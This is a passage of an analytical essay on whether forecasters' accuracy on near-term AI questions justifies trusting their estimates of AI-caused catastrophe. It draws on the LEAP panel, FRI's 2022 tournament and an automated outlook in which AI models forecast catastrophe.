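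But FRI can score a conditional forecast only if its condition comes true. The experts also forecast that cybercrime losses in 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI should publish its total in 2027, but FRI won't know which forecast to score until the end of 2030. If progress is moderate, it can score neither. Even a good record on these questions would concern fraud and elections, and it would be a large step to infer from it that the experts can forecast hundreds of millions of deaths.

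There are two obstacles to putting LEAP's published medians into the formula. In the Wave 1 question on the three scenarios, members predicted the panel's votes, so their answers don't measure the chance of each scenario. Medians also don't combine the way one person's probabilities do.

| Person | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if progress is rapid | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 1% |
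| B | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| C | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 5%, five times the median total.

The experts' actual figures have the same problem. With only two scenarios, one can calculate from the table of medians what probability of rapid progress would make the forecasts consistent. The forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 imply 24%, those for 2050 imply 25% and those for 2100 imply 37.5%. These probabilities should be equal, because all three refer to progress up to the end of 2030. Leaving out the moderate scenario explains part of the mismatch. The rest does not necessarily mean that any expert was inconsistent, because each median may come from a different person.

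### Very small probabilities

People have little practice with probabilities below 1%. Most can feel the difference between 30% and 60%, but 0.03% and 0.3% both seem "very unlikely", even though the second is ten times as large.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey that followed its 2022 tournament, FRI asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When other respondents saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. Neither format can have simply measured a stable belief that people already held. Experts who have thought about the subject for years are probably less affected by how the question is asked, but it would be rash to assume they are immune.

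Wording affects AI researchers too. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that this happens because humans are unable to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Naming a cause presumably made the disaster easier to imagine.

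Rounding may also distort the forecasts. Apart from the two lowest figures, all the experts' medians for AI-caused catastrophe are 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. A member who believes 1.4% for slow progress and 4% for rapid progress might well write 1% and 5%, which turns a ratio of less than three into five. FRI's "roughly 5x" may therefore be partly due to rounding. The effect is worse for the smallest probabilities, since a person who believes 0.3% and rounds to the nearest whole number writes zero, and one who thinks zero sounds reckless writes 1%.

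The medians also look strange when converted to annual rates. Without an assumption about progress, they imply a risk of about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% a year from then until 2050 and 0.06% a year for the rest of the century. Yet the experts expect AI to become far more capable over that time. Perhaps they think safeguards will keep up, or perhaps they picked three modest numbers that rose with each date and did not work out the annual rates.

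The choice of summary statistic can matter just as much. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives the spread of the 1,321 answers to the first of the two wordings in the 2023 survey. The median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. LEAP's medians may likewise hide a minority of experts who are very worried. A policymaker who wants to know how many experts see a serious danger needs the whole distribution.

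### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, FRI began publishing forecasts of catastrophe made by AI models, on a website called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It works as follows:

1. FRI takes the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with no more than one model from each family.
2. Every week, each model chooses its own web searches and reads what it finds. It then submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).
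3. FRI publishes each model's forecasts and the median of the four.

The first four models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. As in LEAP, the threshold for a catastrophe is the death of 10% of the world's population, though the questions are not identical.

| Forecast | AIRO, 10 September 2026 | LEAP's experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
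| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Subtracting the AI risk from the total for 2050 leaves 2.5 percentage points for AIRO and 2.2 for the experts. The gap between the models' forecasts and the experts' therefore comes mostly from AI rather than from wars and plagues.

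FRI's main argument for taking the models seriously is that the best AI systems have about matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. The models can also answer hundreds of questions about different dates and death tolls without fatigue, and they can take account of last week's news. FRI writes only that the ForecastBench result gives "some basis" for believing that AI forecasts may be the best available. It calls automated forecasting a supplement to asking people, and it describes its forecasts of how various policies would change the risk as preliminary.

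The models may be repeating what people have already said, which is another reason for caution. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 language models, without web access. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' answers to the same question. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements and may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. AIRO's models do research before they answer, which should help, but unless FRI prevents it, they can find published estimates of the same risk, including LEAP's.

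Four models are also a small sample, and they may share many errors because OpenAI made two of them and Anthropic made the other two. Their forecasts of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The two middle forecasts must therefore have averaged 6%, which puts both at 4.5% or more, at least three percentage points above Opus 5's.

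With so few models, the headline number can also jump when FRI replaces one of them. Suppose the four forecasts are 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, with a median of 6%. If a new model that forecasts 2% replaces the one that forecasts 7%, the median drops to 3.5%, even though nothing in the world has changed. LEAP's number can also shift when members leave, but losing one of more than 200 experts has little effect.

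Small weekly movements may be noise as well. When Kauk asked the same models the same question five times, differences between models and their settings accounted for only about 54% of the variation in single answers, and the rest was variation between runs. Averaging five runs raised the 54% to 85%, so FRI could reduce the noise simply by running each model several times.

AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. Each model's forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rises by a factor of about 1.4 on the assumption that AI capabilities in six months will be at the 75th percentile of that model's forecast. These conditional forecasts are useful because they show how strongly a model's estimate of the danger depends on the pace of AI. But Alexander, who spoke to FRI's staff, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them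 about a year earlier. The staff he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters at this but would improve gradually.

Alexander also points out that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September OpenAI published its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. If AIRO's models still underestimate progress, their totals will be too low even if they are right about how dangerous very capable AI would be. The models could just as easily overestimate that danger, because their training data on it comes from people worried enough to write about it.

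## Whether accuracy on near-term questions earns trust on catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament is the best test so far of whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views about catastrophe. The participants, about half of them subject experts and half superforecasters, forecast near and distant events about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked partly in teams, with incentives for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The institute published their scores in September 2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by Kučinskas, Rosenberg and colleagues. By then 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

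### Equal scores and opposite errors

The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. The questions could still detect some differences in skill, since a comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

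Individual participants did no better than two simple methods, one that forecasts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so a good score partly reflects a habit of expecting little change. That habit would also lower a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, whether or not catastrophe is unlikely.

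Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of competition math problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
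| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

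So the experts expected faster technical progress in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The first four results are weak evidence about whom to believe on AI because they all depend on the pace of AI progress, though someone deciding that question might reasonably give them more weight than the overall tie.

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. When it divided participants into quarters by accuracy, no quarter was consistently more worried or more relaxed than the others.

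### What 38 questions could have detected

With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to count as statistically significant. That would be sensitive enough to find a moderate relationship if the scores measured skill perfectly. They also contain luck, which weakens any correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that comes from skill)

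If the true correlation between skill and concern about AI is 0.3 and skill accounts for half of the variation in scores, the measured correlation will be about 0.21, and a study of this size would find it significant nearly 80% of the time. If skill accounts for only a fifth of the variation, the measured correlation falls to 0.13, and the study would find it significant less than half the time. The lower share is plausible because related questions provide much less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

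The scores also combined questions on every subject. A participant who was right about language models and wrong about hydrogen would score in the middle, even if only the language model questions bear on AI risk. A correlation that used only the AI questions would be more relevant but even noisier.

The tournament is therefore good evidence against a strong relationship between near-term accuracy and views on extinction risk. FRI would have noticed if nearly all the best forecasters had thought extinction negligible, or if nearly all had thought it likely, but it could have missed a modest tendency in either direction. For a policymaker choosing between the two groups, the tie in accuracy matters more than the correlation. The experts were far more worried about extinction from AI, but three years of results gave no overall reason to prefer either group.

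*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey on another speculative subject, had a similar result. It asked experts about computer systems that might have subjective experience, and scored them on how well they predicted the answers of others in their own field. Of about 50 correlations between this score and the experts' own views, four were significant. If the tests were independent and there were no real relationship, four or more would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The more accurate participants tended to expect very large populations of digital minds to arrive faster, but the score rested on only two questions and measured knowledge of colleagues' opinions, which is a different skill from predicting events.

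### The test on LEAP's public sample

LEAP's own test used the scores of 832 members of the public on 24 earlier questions, all about events less than six months away. The questions included where May 2025 would rank by temperature among Mays in the United States and what Meta's share price would be at the end of that month.

Murphy and colleagues compared these scores with the same people's forecasts about AI. They used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of people's answers, so a few enormous numbers don't distort them. The correlations ran from −0.2 to 0.27, and the largest corresponds to only about 7% of the variation in ranks. The more accurate half of the sample expected less AI progress than the less accurate half on 28% of the 68 forecasts and more on 22%.

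The correlations were weak but had some pattern. Less accurate people tended to expect more from AI in drug discovery, mathematics, electricity use and driverless cars, while more accurate people tended to expect more investment and more use of AI for companionship. Carelessness may explain the less accurate people's higher forecasts. AI's share of electricity use and of ride-hailing trips started at 1% or less, so a careless guess could easily be far too high but hardly far too low.

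The unrelated questions are a strength of this test. Accuracy about the weather doesn't depend on the pace of AI, so the test separates general forecasting skill from a lucky guess that AI would speed up. But it doesn't measure knowledge of AI, which is the main reason to consult experts, and none of the 68 forecasts concerned catastrophe. At least among the public, general forecasting skill differed little between people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress.

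### What will resolve in 2027 and 2030

A stronger test needs scores on AI questions and estimates of catastrophe from the same experts. LEAP has already collected the estimates, in Wave 9. Its questions on driverless cars, electricity, investment, new drugs and AI use at work have a forecast date in 2027, and those on jobs and FrontierMath have one on 1 January 2028. FRI could therefore compare the scores with the estimates during 2028, if enough of the people who answered the early waves also answered Wave 9.

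Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as in many ways a follow-up to the 2022 tournament, with several changes:

- LEAP expects members to answer all or almost all of the questions, so their scores cover nearly the same list.
- Members forecast once, instead of revising their answers over several months.
- There are no teams, so a score reflects one person's judgement.

The older tournament had an advantage over LEAP because it covered subjects as different as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so its scores depended less on a single trend.

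The next group of 2022 questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute lists questions on spending on computer research, the share of adults in rich countries in the labour force, and the share of American GDP from software and information services. It also lists questions on solar and wind power, nuclear weapons and public health emergencies. Some of these bear more directly on human welfare than a benchmark does, but even a good record over eight years would leave a seventy-year gap to the end of the century.

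### Scores as evidence between two schools

There is a sound argument for using near-term results to judge long-run views, and it does not require anyone to be a good forecaster in general. It treats each cluster of opinion as a hypothesis about the world. When an event occurs, the school that thought it more likely gains credibility:

new odds = old odds × (probability the first school gave to the outcome ÷ probability the second school gave to it)

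Suppose the first school gives each of ten independent events a 60% chance, the second gives each a 40% chance, and seven of the events happen. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first school by 60/40, or 1.5, and each that doesn't divides them by 1.5. Overall, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of 1.5^4, or about 5.

If the schools had said 52% and 48%, the same seven events would shift the odds by only about 1.4 to 1. If both had said 60%, the odds wouldn't change. This is a problem for LEAP because its experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about FrontierMath. Those answers can't help anyone choose between the two groups, however far apart the groups may be on catastrophe.

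Correlated questions also provide less evidence than independent ones. With an average correlation of 0.2, ten questions carry about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, so a shift of 5 to 1 shrinks to roughly 1.8 to 1.

The four AI results from 2022 show how much this matters. Multiplying the four ratios in the table, with each group treated as a single forecaster, moves the odds 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If all four results reflect one fact, that language models improved quickly, the right figure is closer to the average ratio, about 2.8 to 1. These odds can then be applied to the groups' medians for extinction from AI by 2100, starting from equal confidence in each group.

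| How the four results count | Odds in favour of the experts | Weighted estimate of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 to 1 | 1.7% |
| As one question | 2.8 to 1 | 2.3% |
| As four independent questions | 65 to 1 | 3.0% |

The estimate always falls between 0.38% and 3%, because the method only divides confidence between the two schools. If the true risk is 20%, or one in a million, both schools are wrong, and scoring their forecasts will not reveal it.

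Some questions are also informative only if they get one particular answer. One of the 2022 questions was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligent machines, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would shift the odds 9 to 1 towards the experts, but a "no" would shift them only about 1.1 to 1 towards the superforecasters.

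People's final confidence also depends on where they start. After a shift of 5 to 1 towards the first school, someone who began at 9 to 1 in its favour will be about 98% confident in it, while someone who began at 9 to 1 against will still give it only 36%. Bringing the second person to 90% would take a shift of 81 to 1. If the schools say 60% and 40% on each question, and the first school is right about the odds, a shift that large needs around 55 independent questions.

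In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) describes science as a way to build evidence so strong that people agree despite different starting points. This can take a long time. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and Cotra reckons that scientific consensus took about another eighty years. A panel might speed this up for AI by getting the schools to state their disagreements in advance, but it can't supply strong evidence where the schools expect the same things.

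The best questions are what FRI calls cruxes, near-term questions on which the schools differ sharply. Murphy and colleagues report that earlier FRI projects found some for AI risk, although debate alone did not bring the two sides together. A useful crux also has to bear on the danger. Two schools might disagree strongly about the price of chips in 2027, but if neither would change its estimate of catastrophe on learning the price, scoring the question would not help show which estimate to trust.

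### Do the same beliefs drive both forecasts?

The argument about schools assumes that people's opinions on different AI questions are correlated, and to some extent they are. LEAP's experts see more danger if AI advances rapidly, so a member who expects rapid progress has a reason to worry more. The responses to AI Digest's survey are consistent with this. Epoch AI reports that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. Most respondents expected such machines by 2040, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

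But forecasters can agree about near-term progress and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree partly about how much benchmark scores mean, and someone with Erdil's view could forecast every score correctly without expecting human-level AI soon. In that survey the two camps were about equally accurate, as one would expect if they disagreed mostly about things other than the near-term questions.

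Experts also disagree about how to interpret tests of AI's ability to do AI research. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey on this disagreement with FRI's help, covering eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. Some people think that automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic and could see the same test results without becoming more alarmed.

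Unlike the other premises, this one can be tested before any outcomes are known. FRI already has members' forecasts of benchmarks, investment and adoption, as well as their forecasts of catastrophe, so it could correlate the two now. If near-term forecasts accounted for, say, a tenth of the variation in members' estimates of catastrophe, then even knowing exactly who was right in the near term would leave most of the disagreement about catastrophe unresolved. The correlation would be worth publishing before anyone spends years waiting for accuracy scores.

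### From months to decades

Superforecasters stayed accurate from one year to the next, and some of the habits that helped them should be useful over any period. They look up how often similar things have happened, break a question into parts and change their minds in small steps. The large gap between the tournament's participants and the public suggests that skill, or at least effort and knowledge, still matters over three years.

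Forecasting habits that work over short periods can fail over long ones. Assuming that things will carry on as they are usually works for six-month forecasts, but over 75 years that assumption is nearly always wrong about something important, and a catastrophe would be that kind of break. Nobody has a record of accurate 75-year forecasts about AI, so no one can show that skill on near-term questions carries over to them.

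In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues discuss the objection that forecasting accuracy falls quickly to chance as the time horizon grows. They concede much of this, and expect the most valuable participants to be people who revise short-range forecasts quickly, helping governments make small adjustments in time, more than people who see far into the future. They argue that improving foresight even one to five years ahead would be very valuable.

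That is a persuasive reason to run forecasting panels, but it supports using the scores only to choose forecasters for near-term questions. On this view, a government should ask its best forecasters about the next few years, and ask them again every few months, but it would have no particular reason to trust what they say about 2100.

Panelists who are better than average on near-term questions could lose most of that advantage on questions about catastrophe, even if the correlation between skills is only moderately weak at each step. Suppose skill at forecasting over months has a correlation of 0.5 with skill over several years, skill over several years has a correlation of 0.5 with skill over decades, and skill over decades has a correlation of 0.5 with skill at judging catastrophes. If each skill depends only on the one before it, the overall correlation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. A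 panelist whose short-range skill is two standard deviations above average would then be expected to be a quarter of a standard deviation above average on catastrophe. These figures are invented, and the true correlations may be stronger.

### From speed to control

The last premise is that people who know how fast AI will advance also know something about whether humans can control it. This has some merit, since faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards and pass laws. Someone who forecast capabilities well because they understood how the systems work may also understand how those systems fail.

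Near-term questions can also be about danger itself. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks from its models during 2025. The median forecasts, as Epoch AI reports them, were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in biological, chemical and nuclear risks. All three happened. Many respondents had doubted that models could meaningfully help people with little training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. So a group that was mostly worried about AI and good at forecasting benchmarks still underestimated one of the year's more alarming developments.

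These questions are much closer to catastrophe than FrontierMath is. If one school had confidently forecast the increases and another had dismissed them, the results would be a good reason to take the first school's warnings more seriously. Murphy and colleagues planned LEAP waves on harmful incidents and AI safety, which could produce more questions of this kind.

Still, a rating of this sort describes what a model could help somebody do, not whether anybody will try or whether safeguards will stop them. Losing control of the AI itself is a separate risk. Many people who fear it expect today's systems to stay mostly manageable and the real difficulty to come with much more capable ones. People who don't fear it also expect today's systems to stay manageable, so a few years without a serious failure would fit both views, and the ratio in the updating formula would be near 1. An early failure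 would be more informative, but the two sides would argue over whether it was a warning or an ordinary software fault that engineers could fix.

Karger and colleagues suggest combining several early warning signs, each related to the long-run outcome but as little as possible to the others. They illustrate this with a scenario in which AI badly disrupts white-collar work by about 2040, for which experts had nominated three early signs in 2015. For control, the same approach might combine questions about how often monitoring catches misbehaviour, how quickly companies repair the faults they find, and whether governments enforce their own rules, though these examples are not from their report. A panel member who forecast all of these well would deserve more trust on catastrophe than one who forecast only benchmark scores well. Choosing the signs would still depend on someone's opinion of what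 leads to catastrophe, and the schools disagree about that too.

### Two readings of the recent misses

LEAP's forecasters, like those of 2022, mostly expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Some people conclude that we should now give more weight to the risk forecasts of those who expected faster progress.

People who think accuracy on near-term questions earns trust on catastrophe have a reasonable case. Todd notes that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, and it also warns about loss of control. Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that sceptics can't simply dismiss the people who expect superintelligence soon, some of whom have impressive forecasting records. Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because methods that work well in other fields keep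 giving forecasts that are too slow here, though he mentions some experts who don't accept that anything unusual is happening. If the usual methods fail on the speed of AI, they may also fail on its dangers, and the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe rest largely on those methods.

The other reading is that the people who expected fast progress have shown only that they were right about its speed. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews the forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, before he co-wrote *AI 2027*. The technical forecasts held up well. Kokotajlo predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, followed by AI agents, and he was about right on the computing power used for the largest training run of 2024. His forecasts about politics, international relations and culture mostly failed. Nardo argues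 that these areas will increasingly decide what happens with AI, and that the methods that worked for technical progress, such as extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart, either can't be applied to them or give wrong answers.

A catastrophe requires both a capable AI system and people who fail to prevent the disaster. A record like Kokotajlo's therefore supports a warning's claims about capability much better than its claims about how people will respond. Williams draws a related distinction between being right about AI's direction and being right about how fast and how far it will go. Someone who foresaw the rise of AI agents could still be wrong that they will lead to superintelligence within a few years.

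The second reading is closer to the truth, except that people who underestimated the speed of AI should raise their estimates of risk. They can do this using their own beliefs about how dangerous each scenario is. A sceptic who thinks rapid progress would carry a 0.5% risk of catastrophe has learned that rapid progress is more likely, but doesn't have to adopt somebody else's estimate of 10%.

The exception is people who reached both conclusions for the same reason. Some of LEAP's members gave AI little chance of solving a famous mathematics problem because they discounted what company leaders said about their own products. If a member also dismisses warnings of catastrophe as company hype, the failed mathematics forecast counts against the catastrophe forecast. The same goes for someone who assumes that anything that sounds like science fiction won't happen. But if a member missed the progress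 in mathematics because of a view about how language models are trained, and thinks catastrophe unlikely because governments respond well to emergencies, the first error doesn't weaken the argument about governments.

The two members might have given identical numbers, so scores can't separate these cases, but their written explanations often could. LEAP has collected such explanations from the start, including more than 600,000 words from experts and superforecasters in its first three waves, and telling these cases apart may be the best use for them. FRI's researchers have written that they look forward to finding the members who were most accurate on questions such as LiveCodeBench Pro and seeing what those members believe about other topics. After a period of unexpectedly fast progress, that method will mostly pick out people who expected fast progress. Their reasons for expecting it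 would help show whether their other opinions deserve the same respect.

### Using a panelist's score today

FRI hasn't published individual scores for LEAP, so for now readers may know only what a few members, such as Todd, have disclosed. More scores will follow, and people will be tempted to treat a good score as a reason to trust that forecaster about extinction.

A good score is a fair reason to trust a panel member more on similar questions over similar periods. If someone has done well on twenty varied questions about AI adoption one or two years ahead, their forecast of adoption next year deserves extra weight. It deserves even more weight if the outcomes depended on different things, and if the member beat colleagues with the same general outlook, because luck is then less likely to explain the score.

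Near-term accuracy should only slightly change how much weight each panel member's catastrophe forecast gets. If one member puts the risk at 5% and another at 0.5%, equal weights give 2.75%. Giving the better scorer 60% of the weight, which is generous on present evidence, gives 3.2% if that is the more worried member and 2.3% if it is the other. Either shift is small compared with the tenfold disagreement between them. Adopting the better scorer's forecast outright would treat a small difference in evidence as decisive.

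Bad scores can be more useful if the reader knows what the forecast depended on. A member might give a low risk of catastrophe because they expect AI to struggle with advanced mathematics until the 2030s. That expectation has already proved wrong, so the estimate needs a new justification. If the member instead expected companies to test dangerous systems carefully before release, the FrontierMath results give no reason to change the estimate.

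It is therefore worth asking panelists for more than a single number: how likely rapid progress is, how dangerous it would be, and what could happen in the next two years to change either answer. A panelist's score is most useful for judging the first answer. Readers have to judge the second by the panelist's reasons, much as they would without a score. The third answer can become a question in the next wave. If two panelists who disagree about catastrophe give different probabilities for it, readers will have some evidence about which of them to believe once the result is known.
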